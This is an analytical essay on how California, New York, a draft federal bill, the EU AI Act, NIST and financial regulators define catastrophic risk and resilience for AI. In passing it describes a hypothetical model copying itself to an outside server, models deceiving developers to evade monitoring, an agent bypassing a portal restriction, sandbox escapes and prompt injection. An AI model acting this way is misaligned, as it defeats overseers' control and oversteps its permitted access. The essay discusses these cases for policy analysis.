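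Harm can also build up over years. A model acting without human supervision might pose as a bank employee and steal $4,000 from each of 300,000 people over three years. The victims would lose $1.2 billion, and theft by false pretence is on the list. The law probably does not cover this case, because the losses come from hundreds of thousands of separate thefts, although the July draft's "course of conduct" would have covered it. The careers apps that give women worse salary advice would also fall outside the law, both because their harm is spread over many separate cases and because discrimination is not on the list.

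Finally, suppose a model copies itself to an outside server and runs there for a week before engineers find it, without harming anyone. The definition lists evading control only as a way of causing casualties or damage, so the escape is not in itself a catastrophic risk. It might be strong evidence of one if a similar escape could foreseeably kill more than 50 people, but the developer makes that assessment.

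The list also misses some accidents. A model that runs a water plant without supervision might change the chemical dosing to save money and poison 60 people. Murder requires malice in California, so a person who did this out of carelessness would probably not be guilty of it. If the model also had not attacked a computer system or evaded anyone's control, the law would not apply. SB 1047 might have covered the case, because it included crimes of gross negligence.

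### What developers have to do

Both laws apply to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The count includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The heavier duties apply only to "large" developers, which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

Large developers must publish and follow a framework that describes how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. When they release a new model, they must publish summaries of their risk assessments. They must also regularly send the state summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally. The laws therefore cover unreleased models, which the AI Act may not. Smaller frontier developers need to publish only basic facts, such as a model's release date, languages and intended uses, though they too must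 report serious incidents.

The committee added a revenue threshold of $100 million in July to spare start-ups, and the legislature raised it to $500 million by September in response to the opposition. Newsom's advisers had warned against such thresholds, citing the Chinese company DeepSeek as proof that small firms can build influential and possibly risky models. The trade groups quoted this warning in their letter. Under the law, a firm with $400 million in revenue could train one of the world's most capable models without ever publishing a risk assessment.

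Compute is an imperfect proxy for danger, as the EU has also found. New York's original text addressed one gap by including models distilled from a frontier model if their computing cost more than $5 million, but the amended law has no such clause. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to these definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, but only the legislature can adopt them.

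Neither law prohibits the release of a dangerous model. A company could publish an assessment concluding that its model poses a catastrophic risk and release the model the same day, if its own framework allowed this. The July draft of SB 53 would have required the company to explain that decision. A company must follow its own framework, so its promises have legal force, but this also gives it a reason to promise less. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2% of such a company's revenue. New York's maximum rises to $3 million for repeat violations.

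### Incidents that need not be reported

The laws also require developers to report "critical safety incidents", within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must notify an authority such as the police within 24 hours.

In July, the bill counted any unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, as a critical safety incident. The final law counts such access only if it results in death or bodily injury. It also counts loss of control only if it causes death or injury, whereas in July property damage was enough. According to the committee, the legislature limited these categories to actual harm in response to opposition.

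The change made the law narrower without making it easier to apply. Investigators can often establish within days whether somebody stole a model's weights, but finding out whether the theft later led to an injury may take years, and the developer may never know. If a foreign intelligence service copied the weights of a leading American model, the developer would have no duty under this provision until somebody was hurt.

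The exception is that developers must report a model that deceives them to get around their controls or monitoring, even if no one is hurt. The deception must happen outside a test designed to provoke it, and it must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk". The model that copied itself to an outside server would count only if it had deceived its developer and its behaviour met that standard. The OpenAI agent that opened files on Australia's Medicare portal would not seem to count, because it hurt nobody and the restriction it bypassed belonged to the portal, not to OpenAI.

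Under SB 1047 and New York's original text, by contrast, theft of model weights or a model's escape was reportable if it provided evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, even if no harm followed. A company would still have had to decide how much evidence was enough, so Hochul's complaint about specificity has some force here.

California's law has two definitions of a critical safety incident. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the whistleblower section, under which the theft of model weights also counts if it leads to property damage. The property damage wording is probably left over from an earlier draft.

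California's emergency services office must produce anonymised reports on the incidents every year from January 2027, and New York must do so from 2028. A low figure will not necessarily mean that models rarely misbehave, because developers do not have to report most misbehaviour.

### What a fixed number settles

The best argument for the numerical threshold is that people can apply it consistently. After a disaster, officials in California and New York would count the same casualties and reach the same answer, whereas under SB 1047 they could have disagreed about what "mass casualties" meant. The threshold also helps companies by keeping chatbot errors and ordinary fraud out of their catastrophic risk assessments.

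But most of the duties apply before any disaster, when there are no casualties to count. A developer preparing to release a model has to decide whether there is a "foreseeable and material risk" of more than 50, and the law sets no probability for "material". Compare two hypothetical models:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance per year of contributing to an attack | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10,000 |
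| People killed in the attack | 40 | 10,000 |
| Expected deaths per year | 4 | 1 |
| Catastrophic risk? | No | Only if 1 in 10,000 is "material" |

Model A is expected to cause four times as many deaths as model B, but it can never count as a catastrophic risk, while model B might, depending on how an undefined word is interpreted. In the terms of Guide 51, the legislators set an exact severity but left the probability almost entirely open. This resembles the severity-first reading of the EU's formula.

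Legislators had good reasons to leave a probability out of the law. Nobody can defend an estimate of 1 in 10,000 for an attack that has never happened, and a fixed probability would invite risk hacking. Ordinary law on negligence and defective products may also deal with model A. Still, the exact casualty figure can make the whole definition look more precise than it is. The trade groups also objected to imprecision, calling the whistleblower clause, which requires a "specific and substantial danger" resulting from a catastrophic risk, inherently subjective and asking for a bright line.

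The casualty threshold works reasonably well for deciding which dangers a company's published framework must discuss, but it is a poor basis for incident reports, because regulators learn most from failures that stopped short of disaster. A better rule would require companies to report specific events, such as stolen weights or disabled monitoring, regardless of casualties. It would be at least as easy to enforce, since July's clause on unauthorised access to weights required no estimate of risk.

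### A federal draft with the same threshold

In October 2026 Anthropic confirmed that it was circulating a draft federal bill that would use the same figures to give the government a stronger power. The government could block a model's release or use if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, which draws on a report by Politico. California's list also includes chemical and nuclear weapons and crimes such as murder.

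Independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and examine the companies and their models. Companies could pay the evaluators, as long as the payment did not depend on the result. An evaluator who found an "imminent enumerated risk" would have to tell the department within 72 hours. The department could then ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend the model, and no other agency could suspend one.

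The definition would be harder to apply here than in the state laws, because a judge would have to decide, before any attack, whether more than 50 casualties were both foreseeable and imminent. Evaluators might show that a model gives a beginner expert help with a pathogen, but that alone would not show that an attack was imminent, so government lawyers would probably also need evidence about would-be attackers. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* notes that none of the industry's recent incidents, such as test models escaping their sandboxes, caused harm close to the threshold.

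Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the proposal "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a competing House bill. That bill would also let the government halt deployment of dangerous models, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*.

Anthropic's draft would override state rules on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports, including parts of the California law that the company had supported. In June 2026 Anthropic had written that states should keep full authority to legislate unless there was a strong federal law.

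Anthropic also has a direct interest in who may suspend a model. That same month the US government used export controls to force the company to withdraw its two most advanced models for nearly three weeks. Under the draft, officials would have to convince a judge that a catastrophe was imminent before they could suspend a model on safety grounds.

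## Resilience as a property of an AI system: the AI Act and the NIST framework

California and New York define catastrophic risk by how bad a failure could be. Other texts address a system's ability to cope when something goes wrong, usually called "resilience". Article 15 of the AI Act makes resilience a legal requirement for high-risk systems but does not define it. The AI Risk Management Framework, which the US standards agency NIST published in January 2023, defines both resilience and robustness, but it is voluntary.

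### One word for accidents and attacks

Under Article 15(1), high-risk systems must achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and perform consistently in those respects throughout their lifecycle. The article uses "resilient" to explain both robustness and cybersecurity. Paragraph 4, on robustness, requires systems to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings. Paragraph 5, on cybersecurity, requires them to be resilient against outsiders who try to change their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities.

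In the AI Act, robustness and cybersecurity differ in the cause of the failure, as *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) explains. Suppose a program sorts emergency calls by urgency. If it misjudges a call because a bad phone line garbled the sound, the failure concerns robustness. If it misjudges a call because a prankster played a sound designed to fool it, the failure concerns cybersecurity. Machine-learning researchers call both robustness, and distinguish "natural" from "adversarial" robustness.

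The Commission, like the researchers, used to treat resilience to attack as part of robustness. Its expert group's 2019 ethics guidelines put it under technical robustness, and its 2020 white paper put it under "robustness and accuracy". The Commission moved it to cybersecurity in its 2021 proposal. Nolte and colleagues found that Recital 27 still describes resistance to tampering as technical robustness. Readers still confuse robustness with cybersecurity. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) describes robustness in Article 15 as a system's ability to work as intended when people deliberately try to subvert its safeguards, which is closer to what the Act calls cybersecurity.

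The recitals use "resilient" just as loosely. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026), which turns the Act's requirements into legal compliance questions for hiring, quotes Recital 75, under which systems should be resilient "in relation to harmful or otherwise undesirable behaviour". The article describes a system withstanding faults, but the recital describes it withstanding its own bad behaviour, which an engineer would call the result of a fault.

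The boundary between accidents and attacks matters because providers must take technical and organisational measures against accidents, but Article 15(5) mentions only technical solutions against attacks. Training staff to restore a hacked system is an organisational measure, and Nolte and colleagues find it unclear whether the article requires it.

### From "shall be resilient" to "as resilient as possible"

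*The Dangers of Computational Law and Cybersecurity* (Ludvigsen, Nagaraja and Daly, 2022) discusses the Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act, in which the robustness duty was unqualified. The draft stated that high-risk systems "shall be resilient as regards errors, faults or inconsistencies". The final Act requires them to be "as resilient as possible".

Read literally, the draft would have let an authority prove a breach just by showing that a fault had disrupted the system, even if nobody could have prevented it. Every provider would eventually have broken such a rule, because no defence is perfect, which Ludvigsen and colleagues treat as a basic assumption of security engineering. Authorities would have had to choose which unavoidable breaches to punish, or courts would have had to read a limit into the text, which providers would have learned only from the judgments.

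The final wording imposes a duty of effort. An authority now has to show that the provider could have done more, judged by the system's intended purpose and the generally acknowledged state of the art. This is fairer to providers, but it requires expert evidence about what was possible when the provider built the system.

It is less clear whether the change also lowered the standard. Nolte and colleagues compare "as resilient as possible" with the plain "resilient" that remains in the paragraph on cybersecurity, and conclude that the robustness duty is stricter. They suggest that providers have more control over errors in their own systems than over attackers. On this reading, a provider can stop once its system is resilient enough against attacks, but must keep improving its handling of faults as long as improvement is possible. Lawyers can argue that the change lowered the standard or that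 it raised it, because "resilient" has no threshold, so a duty to be resilient can mean perfection or a decent minimum.

Taken at face value, the new wording can also conflict with the duty to be accurate. Some researchers have found that making a model more robust lowers its accuracy on ordinary inputs, though others think that the two goals are compatible. Suppose the provider of the emergency-call program can choose between two versions:

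- The standard version is 95% accurate on clear calls and 70% accurate on noisy ones.
- The hardened version is 90% accurate on clear calls and 80% accurate on noisy ones.

If nine calls in ten are clear, the standard version is right 0.9 × 95 + 0.1 × 70 = 92.5% of the time and the hardened one 89%. The hardened version is as resilient as possible but gets 35 more calls wrong in every 1,000. A court would probably not require the hardened version, because Article 9 lets providers strike an "appropriate balance" between the requirements.

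### NIST's definitions

NIST took its definition of robustness from ISO/IEC TS 5723, a 2022 vocabulary of trustworthiness, and adapted its definition of resilience from the same document. A robust system can "maintain its level of performance under a variety of circumstances". A system is resilient if it can withstand unexpected adverse events, or unexpected changes in its environment or use. It is also resilient if it can maintain its functions and structure through change and "degrade safely and gracefully when this is necessary".

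The framework treats robustness as part of being "valid and reliable" and puts resilience in a separate category, "secure and resilient". After defining resilience there, NIST explains that security includes resilience, which it now describes as the ability to "return to normal function after an unexpected adverse event". A system that safely loses half its functions and never recovers them meets the definition but not this later description.

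Neither passage sets a time limit, whereas the definition that Eigner and colleagues drew from NIST's own security glossary requires recovery in good time.

| | AI Act, Article 15 | NIST framework |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness | Being as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies | Maintaining performance under a variety of circumstances |
| Resilience | Not defined; applies to both faults and attacks | Withstanding unexpected events or change, or degrading safely; also described as returning to normal |
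| Backup and fail-safe plans | Optional ways to achieve robustness | Part of a wider expectation that systems can fail safely |
| Time allowed for recovery | None stated | None stated |
| Legal force | Binding on providers of high-risk systems | Voluntary |

A voluntary text can still have legal effects if a legislature refers to it. Colorado's 2024 law on high-risk AI, as enacted, let companies cite compliance with the NIST framework as part of a defence.

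### A deep drop and a long one

Two hypothetical versions of the emergency-call program, a use the AI Act lists as high-risk, show what the definitions leave open. Each handles 100 calls an hour, day and night, and is normally 95% accurate. Then a fault in the telephone network distorts callers' voices. System A's accuracy falls to 60% for four hours, until engineers switch it to a backup. System B's falls to 85% for ten days, until its provider retrains it.

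One way to compare them is to multiply the size of the drop by its duration:

- System A: 35 points × 4 hours = 140 point-hours
- System B: 10 points × 240 hours = 2,400 point-hours

At 100 calls an hour, one point-hour is one extra misjudged call. System A therefore misjudges 140 more calls than usual, and system B 2,400 more. Other measures give different rankings.

| Measure | System A | System B | Better system |
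|---|---|---|---|
| Largest drop in accuracy | 35 points | 10 points | B |
| Time to recover | 4 hours | 10 days | A |
| Total loss | 140 point-hours | 2,400 point-hours | A |
| Standard deviation over 30 days | 2.6 points | 4.7 points | A |
| Standard deviation over the first 24 hours | 13 points | 0 points | B |

The standard deviation measures how much accuracy varies over a period. Article 15(1) requires systems to perform "consistently", and Nolte and colleagues suggest that low variance over time could count as consistent performance. System A is more consistent over a month, but system B looks perfectly consistent over the first day because its accuracy stays at 85%.

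System B would probably do better under Article 15(4), if being resilient to faults means losing as little performance as possible. The word "consistently" favours system A when the authority looks at a whole month. So does the duty in Article 9 to reduce harm, since system A misjudges far fewer calls. The Act does not rank these provisions, so a provider of either system could argue that it complied.

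NIST's definitions make the disagreement clearer. Under them, system B is more robust and degrades more gracefully, while system A is better at returning to normal function. Article 15 explains robustness by resilience and so has no separate word for recovery. The NIST framework does not settle which system to buy, since desirable characteristics can conflict and it leaves organisations to weigh them in context.

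Total loss does not settle the question either, because errors that come all at once count the same as errors spread over a week. System A misjudges 160 of 400 calls in its bad four hours, and an ambulance service might run out of vehicles. System B misjudges 15 calls an hour instead of the usual 5. Dispatchers might catch the extra errors, or they might not notice for days that anything was wrong.

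To decide, somebody has to set limits beforehand. For example, a regulator could require accuracy to stay above 80% and to return to 93% within a day. System A would fail the limit on depth, and system B would fail the limit on duration. If the only limit were 500 point-hours, system A would pass.

Auditors have begun to make choices of this kind. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar, 2026), from the auditing firm Eticas, uses published test results on whether a version of GPT-4 reveals email addresses that users have given it. The model did so in none of the trials when testers simply asked, in 51% after they showed it one example of such a leak, and in 84% after three. The average is 45%, but Eticas grades the model by the worst result because an average would hide how easily the protection fails. That is sensible for attacks, because attackers can aim at a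 system's weakest point. A network fault is not aimed at anything, so the total number of misjudged calls may be a better guide to its effect.

### What machine-learning tests measure

Researchers usually measure a model's robustness by comparing its accuracy on ordinary test data with its accuracy on altered data. The smaller the difference, the more robust the model. A bad model can score well on this measure, since one that is right half the time on both sets would count as perfectly robust.

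Whether a system counts as robust also depends on how its accuracy is measured. Nolte and colleagues mention a hospital's new X-ray machine, which changes how the images look, as one cause of natural shifts in data. Suppose a program checks 1,000 scans, of which 50 show a fracture. With the old machine it finds 45 fractures and raises 10 false alarms, so it is right about 985 scans. With the new machine it finds only 25 fractures, with the same number of false alarms, and is right about 965. Its accuracy has fallen only from 98.5% to 96.5%, but its recall, the share of real fractures it finds, has fallen from 90% to 50%. A provider who reports only accuracy can call the program robust even though it now misses half of the fractures.

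Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025) argue in *Lost in Vagueness* that calling a system robust requires saying which aspect of its performance should stay stable and under which disturbances, because robustness is not a fixed property of a system. For a filter that keeps harmful videos from children, it is worse to let a bad video through than to block a good one. A shop may accept false alarms from a system that catches most shoplifters. Resistance to deliberate attacks is crucial for a self-driving car but may not matter to an epidemiologist forecasting the spread of a virus.

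Tests of this kind compare datasets and do not measure time, so they would capture system A's 35-point drop but not the backup that ended it after four hours. Article 15 applies to the whole system, including sensors, databases and backups, whereas researchers mostly test models. Nolte and colleagues conclude that providers have to assess the components individually and then combine the results.

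*Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) overstates Article 15 when it says the article concerns the ability to "recover safely from failures" and mandates fallback mechanisms. The article only lists backup and fail-safe plans as ways providers may achieve robustness. But some of the paper's proposed checks would fill the gap in ordinary tests. One is to confirm that the provider monitors changes in the data. Another is chaos engineering, in which engineers deliberately break parts of a system in realistic conditions and watch what happens. For example, testers could distort the sound on a copy of each emergency-call program and record how long it takes to return to 95%, which an accuracy benchmark does not measure.

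### What the draft standards add

The Commission left the details to European standards. By late 2025, the standards bodies had adopted only one international document on robustness, a technical report on neural networks that Tamponi and colleagues call highly generic. The report describes robustness as maintaining performance under any circumstances, while NIST's definition refers to "a variety of circumstances". No system works under all circumstances, so a provider could not use the European wording to determine whether its system is robust enough.

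More specific standards on robustness are in preparation. In November 2025 Tamponi and colleagues doubted that these would be detailed enough, because they were meant to cover every kind of AI. The Commission had requested specifications for particular sectors where appropriate. By October 2026 none of the robustness standards had a reference in the Official Journal.

Work on cybersecurity is further along. CEN-CENELEC sent its draft standard prEN 18282, *Artificial intelligence*, to national members for enquiry on 7 May 2026, more than eight months late. The June catalogue entry gave 12 January 2027 as the forecast publication date. The draft defines cybersecurity for AI systems as the activities needed to make a system "resilient" against malicious third parties, which repeats the word from the Act that the standard should explain.

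The draft is more useful on what providers have to do. It covers five kinds of problem:

- manipulated training data
- manipulated models
- inputs designed to cause mistakes
- attacks that extract confidential information
- flaws in the model itself

For each, it sets out measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control an attack. "Control" means limiting the consequences over time so that the system can keep operating within acceptable risk, which is close to NIST's idea of degrading safely. The five measures give engineers a sequence to plan for.

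The sections on testing are narrower than the list of measures. They cover data poisoning, adversarial inputs, leaks of confidential information, exploitation of the model and red-teaming, but none has a heading for recovery. A provider could therefore have a plan for resolving an attack without having measured how long it takes to carry out. Organisational controls, on which recovery often depends, are mostly in an annex of recommendations.

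The draft also contains two definitions of risk. One is the Act's, which combines the probability and severity of harm. The other, for "cybersecurity risk", comes from the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of digital products, and measures loss or disruption from an incident. A note connects this second definition with harm to an organisation. Providers are supposed to use the draft together with prEN 18228, the draft standard on risk management, which excludes risks to organisations. If thieves copied a company's model without affecting any user, the theft would count as a loss to the company under the cybersecurity definition, but under prEN 18228 it would matter only if it could harm people's health, safety or rights.

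Providers of many digital products will have another way to comply. Under Recital 19 of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a high-risk system that meets the essential requirements of the Cyber Resilience Act should count as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements, as far as its declaration of conformity covers them. The Cyber Resilience Act already contained this rule, and the amendment repeats it in the AI Act to make it easier to find. No similar rule exists for robustness.

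CEN-CENELEC states that the cybersecurity draft "does not provide guarantees against all possible attacks". If a technique is not reasonably attainable, a provider can use another and justify the choice in its documentation. This accurately reflects the state of the field, but it means that auditors will often be judging how well a provider has justified its choice.

### Leaving the word undefined

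The best defence of the vague wording is that a precise definition would have become outdated. When the Commission wrote its proposal in 2021, research on attacks concentrated on small changes to images. A statutory definition of resilience based on those changes would have missed prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document that a chatbot reads. The cybersecurity draft now has to cover prompt injection, and the duty to resist attempts to alter a system's use or outputs applies to it without an amendment. Because providers must take account of the state of the art, the duty also becomes more demanding as defences improve.

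Tamponi and colleagues' argument further supports this defence. If robustness depends on the use, the data and the model, then no legislature could write one test for both X-ray programs and recruitment software. But they think vagueness leaves providers with too much to interpret and too much room for arbitrary choices. They propose general standards for shared terms, specific standards for each field, and a repository of methods that providers and others can update, because a fixed standard would also soon be out of date.

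An open term keeps up with technology only if someone keeps specifying what it requires. Standards are meant to do this, but they are late. Until they are published, each provider chooses which disturbances to test and which metrics to report. For example, the provider of the X-ray program can report accuracy, and the provider of system B can test for one day.

Legislators could have avoided both a vague term and a fixed number by requiring every provider to state which aspect of performance must stay stable, which disturbances the system should withstand, how far performance may fall and how long recovery may take. These requirements would not depend on a particular technology, and each provider could set figures that suit its product. The Act partly does this by requiring instructions for use to include the level of robustness that the provider has tested. The instructions do not have to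 include a recovery time, so the ambulance service would not learn from them that system B could take ten days to recover.

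## Resilience as a property of firms and societies

An ambulance service whose call-sorting program fails can still send help in time if it has enough dispatchers to sort calls by hand. The service is then resilient even though the program is not. The AI Act and NIST mostly use "resilience" for the program, but financial regulators use it for the firm that depends on the program. Some AI policy now extends the word to whole societies, which have to cope with AI systems they neither built nor bought.

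### Impact tolerances in UK finance

British financial regulators assume that systems will sometimes fail. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises banks and insurers, defines operational resilience as the ability of firms and the financial sector to "prevent, adapt to, respond to, recover from, and learn from operational disruptions". Its rules took effect in March 2022, and firms had until March 2025 to comply fully.

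A firm first identifies its important business services. A service to outside customers is important if its disruption could threaten the firm itself or, for the most important firms, the stability of the UK financial system. A bank's payment service would normally qualify, but its payroll department would not. Internal steps must also be resilient if the service cannot run without them. In the PRA's example, a firm cannot execute a trade until its risk department clears it.

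For each service, the firm sets an impact tolerance, the most disruption it can tolerate. Under the PRA's *Operational Resilience Requirements*, the tolerance must specify a length of time or a point in time, along with any other relevant measures. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which protects customers, defines the limit partly by "intolerable harm" to clients in its glossary entry *impact tolerance*. *Three peaks of consumer protection* (2023), by the law firm Browne Jacobson, explains this as harm from which consumers cannot easily recover, such as when a firm cannot put a client back into the correct financial position.

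Firms then test whether they could stay within their tolerances in "severe but plausible" scenarios, such as corrupted data or the loss of a supplier. The PRA also expects them to test some scenarios in which they would probably fail, because managers and supervisors learn from those tests.

The PRA tells firms to ignore the cause and probability of a disruption when they set a tolerance. An impact tolerance concerns only severity, unlike risk as Guide 51 defines it. A bank assumes that a data-centre fire has happened and counts the hours of disruption, without having to show whether the fire is a 1 in 500 or a 1 in 5,000 event. This avoids estimates that nobody can defend and leaves less room for risk hacking, although someone still has to decide which scenarios are "plausible".

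### The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to financial firms since January 2025. Its definition of digital operational resilience, as reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman, covers the technical capabilities that support "the continued provision of financial services and their quality". The mention of quality matters for AI because a service can continue while its quality falls.

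DORA covers technology in more detail than the British rules do. Firms must document every process that depends on an outside technology supplier, look for single points of failure and test their continuity plans at least once a year, according to the official text on EUR-Lex. European authorities also oversee the most critical suppliers directly. In November 2025 they designated 19, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft, according to TLT's *EU regulators designate critical ICT third-party providers under DORA*.

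### A fraud model that gets worse

Suppose a bank handles a million payments a day, of which 500 are fraudulent and worth £400 each on average. An outside company runs a fraud model that checks every payment and normally stops 400 of the 500 frauds. The bank has set an impact tolerance of eight hours for its payment service.

One day the model goes offline for six hours, and the bank suspends payments until it returns. Months later the supplier updates the model, which then stops only 250 frauds a day. The model still responds as quickly as before, and the bank takes 60 days to discover the problem.

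| | The model goes offline | The model gets worse |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the problem | 6 hours | 60 days |
| Time without payments | 6 hours | None |
| Within a tolerance of 8 hours? | Yes | Yes |
| Extra frauds | 0 | 9,000 |
| Extra losses | £0 | £3.6 million |

A tolerance stated only in hours misses the second event. The model's overall accuracy would not reveal much either because, as with the X-ray program, it would barely change, falling by 0.015 percentage points.

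In *The AI Resilience Gap*, Shelby (2026) calls this silent degradation and argues that regulators did not design the resilience rules to detect it. The criticism is fair for tolerances stated in hours but too harsh for the rules as a whole. The PRA states that a service with "insufficient integrity" is not within its tolerance, even if it is still running. The FCA's *SYSC 15A Operational resilience* also tells firms to consider the loss of data integrity when they set a tolerance. In the EU, incident reports must count clients whom an incident "adversely impacted" as well as those who could not use the service, according to Advisera's *Commission Delegated Regulation that supports DORA regulation*.

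But the PRA does not specify how much integrity is sufficient, and the bank could argue that its payment data are intact even though its fraud checks are poor. It could also argue that the event never reached the limits in the rules. If it refunds the victims, the harm may not be "intolerable", and £3.6 million is unlikely to threaten a bank of that size.

A time limit can also encourage the wrong response. Once the bank finds the fault, it can suspend payments and use up its eight hours, or keep the service running and let more frauds through. The PRA recognises that continuing a service may do more harm than suspending it, and says that a tolerance should not force firms to act inappropriately.

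Shelby proposes that tolerances cover correctness as well as time, so that a firm decides beforehand when a worsening model counts as failed. The bank has a natural threshold if it has kept its old rule-based software, which stops 325 of the 500 frauds. Once the model stops fewer than that, the bank would do better with the old software.

The bank could detect the change by running 1,000 past frauds through the model every day. On the first day after the update, the number the model stops would fall from about 800 to about 500. The test would not detect a change in criminals' methods, because past frauds do not include new tricks. Shelby concedes that monitoring is harder when a supplier hides the model's workings and can replace it without notice.

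The old software also has to work when the bank needs it. If nobody has updated its rules for three years, it may no longer stop 325 frauds. In Shelby's words, a fallback that is "documented but not resourced is not a control".

### Trustworthy but not resilient

Shelby uses cases like this to argue that governance aimed at trustworthiness does not deliver resilience. The AI Act, the NIST framework and similar texts mainly cover whether a system is accurate, fair, documented and under human oversight, while the resilience rules cover whether a service survives when a system fails. A bank could have excellent documents for its fraud model and nothing to replace it with if it fails. Different departments also handle the two kinds of rules, and Shelby believes that these departments rarely share a list of the AI systems the bank depends on.

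The argument is sound, although Shelby's cases are hypothetical and the paper does not measure how many firms have this problem. The argument also applies in reverse. A bank that can switch between two suppliers is resilient, but if both suppliers' models wrongly block payments by immigrants, the bank treats those customers unfairly whichever it uses. The AI Act would do little about this, because its high-risk entry on credit scoring excludes software that detects financial fraud.

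Some weaknesses are invisible to any one firm, such as many banks holding the same bonds. If ten banks use the same fraud model, a criminal who finds a trick that works at one can use it at all ten. Britain's Treasury can designate suppliers whose failure would threaten financial stability, and regulators can then examine firms' shared dependence on them. Shelby expects the Treasury to designate major AI and cloud companies.

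On 15 May 2026, the Bank of England, the FCA and HM Treasury issued a joint statement on frontier AI (Regulation Tomorrow, *BoE, FCA and HM Treasury publish joint statement on frontier AI models*, 2026). In the full text, published by the FCA, they warned that the most advanced models already exceed what a skilled practitioner could achieve in cyberattacks, and work faster and more cheaply. They want boards to understand the threat and firms to fix vulnerabilities faster, check their suppliers' software and recover quickly. According to a footnote, the statement introduces no new expectations.

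The statement covers attackers' use of AI, so it offers little help to a bank whose own model gets worse. Financial regulators supervise banks and insurers, so they have little choice but to address the statement to financial firms and not to the companies that build the models. Governments that adopt resilience as a policy for society as a whole can choose whom to address.

### Societal resilience

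The International AI Safety Report grew out of the Bletchley summit and summarises research on advanced AI for governments. Its 2026 edition (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines societal resilience by how well a society can "resist, absorb, recover from, and adapt to shocks and harms", and gives examples of each.

| | Biological attacks | Cyberattacks | Fake images and audio |
|---|---|---|---|
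| Resist | Screening of orders for synthetic DNA | Extra login checks | Media literacy |
| Absorb | Contact tracing and quarantine | Isolating infected computers | Detecting and labelling fakes |
| Recover | Stockpiles of vaccines and medicines | Restoring data from offline backups | Corrections and warnings to the public |
| Adapt | Stronger international rules | Reporting incidents so that others can learn | Legal liability for undisclosed fakes |

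Companies that make DNA to order can screen for dangerous sequences and refuse to produce them. An incident response plan determines who isolates the infected computers after a cyberattack and who restores the service. Media literacy programmes teach people what AI-generated content can and cannot do.

Bengio and colleagues find little concrete evidence that most resilience measures work against harms from AI. The examples in their table come from risks that did not involve AI. Response plans for cyberattacks are relatively mature, while software for detecting AI-generated content is at an early stage. Research on disasters, climate and health suggests that preparation can reduce damage, but also shows that a failure in one part can undermine a good plan. After Hurricane Sandy hit New York in 2012, the airports reopened fairly quickly, but flights remained late because road and rail delays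 kept airline staff from getting to work.

The definition of resilience is unsettled. The glossary defines it as the ability to "absorb, adapt to, and recover from" harm. It leaves out "resist", which Bengio and colleagues explain as making a shock less likely or less severe before it happens. DNA screening is therefore a resilience measure in the main text but hardly fits the glossary definition, under which resilience seems to begin once something has gone wrong. If "resist" is included, the term covers almost anything that reduces risk, even independent audits of AI systems before release.

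Since 2017, the UN's disaster-risk office has similarly defined resilience as the ability of exposed communities to resist, absorb, adapt to and recover from the effects of hazards. The definition also includes timely recovery and preserving essential functions, so planners can specify how quickly to recover and which functions are essential. But the office mostly deals with hazards like earthquakes, which people have to prepare for because nobody can prevent them, whereas the company that makes an AI model can redesign it or decide not to release it.

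### Who pays for resilience

The term "resilience" appeals to people who disagree about how dangerous AI is. Someone who doubts that AI will help terrorists can still support DNA screening, because it also stops dangerous orders from people who do not use AI. Offline backups protect hospitals against ordinary ransomware, and media literacy helps people recognise ordinary fraud. Like an impact tolerance, these measures can be worthwhile whatever the probability of an AI disaster. The International AI Safety Report includes a chapter on resilience even though its contributors differ on how severe the risks may become.

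Societal resilience also requires little of AI developers, which makes it easy for them to support. Microsoft and OpenAI set up a $2 million Societal Resilience Fund for projects such as education campaigns and watermarks for AI-generated media. *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience* (Simons, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) reports that technology companies have used the word "resilience" both to promote their philanthropy and to argue against regulation. The paper warns that the word could become an "empty buzzword", and raises the objection that it makes AI seem inevitable and shifts responsibility to the people who have to adjust to the technology.

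Requiring only the potential victims to act can be wasteful as well as unfair. Suppose a developer could spend $5 million on a safeguard that stops criminals from using its model to attack hospitals, and that without it, 2,000 hospitals would each have to spend $50,000 on better backups, or $100 million in total. If the law requires only the hospitals to act, society pays 20 times as much, and the developer has no reason to choose the cheaper solution. Bengio and colleagues similarly argue that developers bear only part of the potential cost of the risks they create and have limited incentives to invest in resilience.

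The usual reply is that some dangerous capabilities will spread whatever any one developer does. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues, 2025) cites an argument by Bernardi and others that restricting what models can do will become less effective as training gets cheaper, the same trend that weakens the EU's compute threshold. Companies can also publish a model's weights, which Bengio and colleagues note they cannot take back. A safeguard on one company's model does not protect a hospital against an attacker who uses another model, so the hospital will eventually need the backups.

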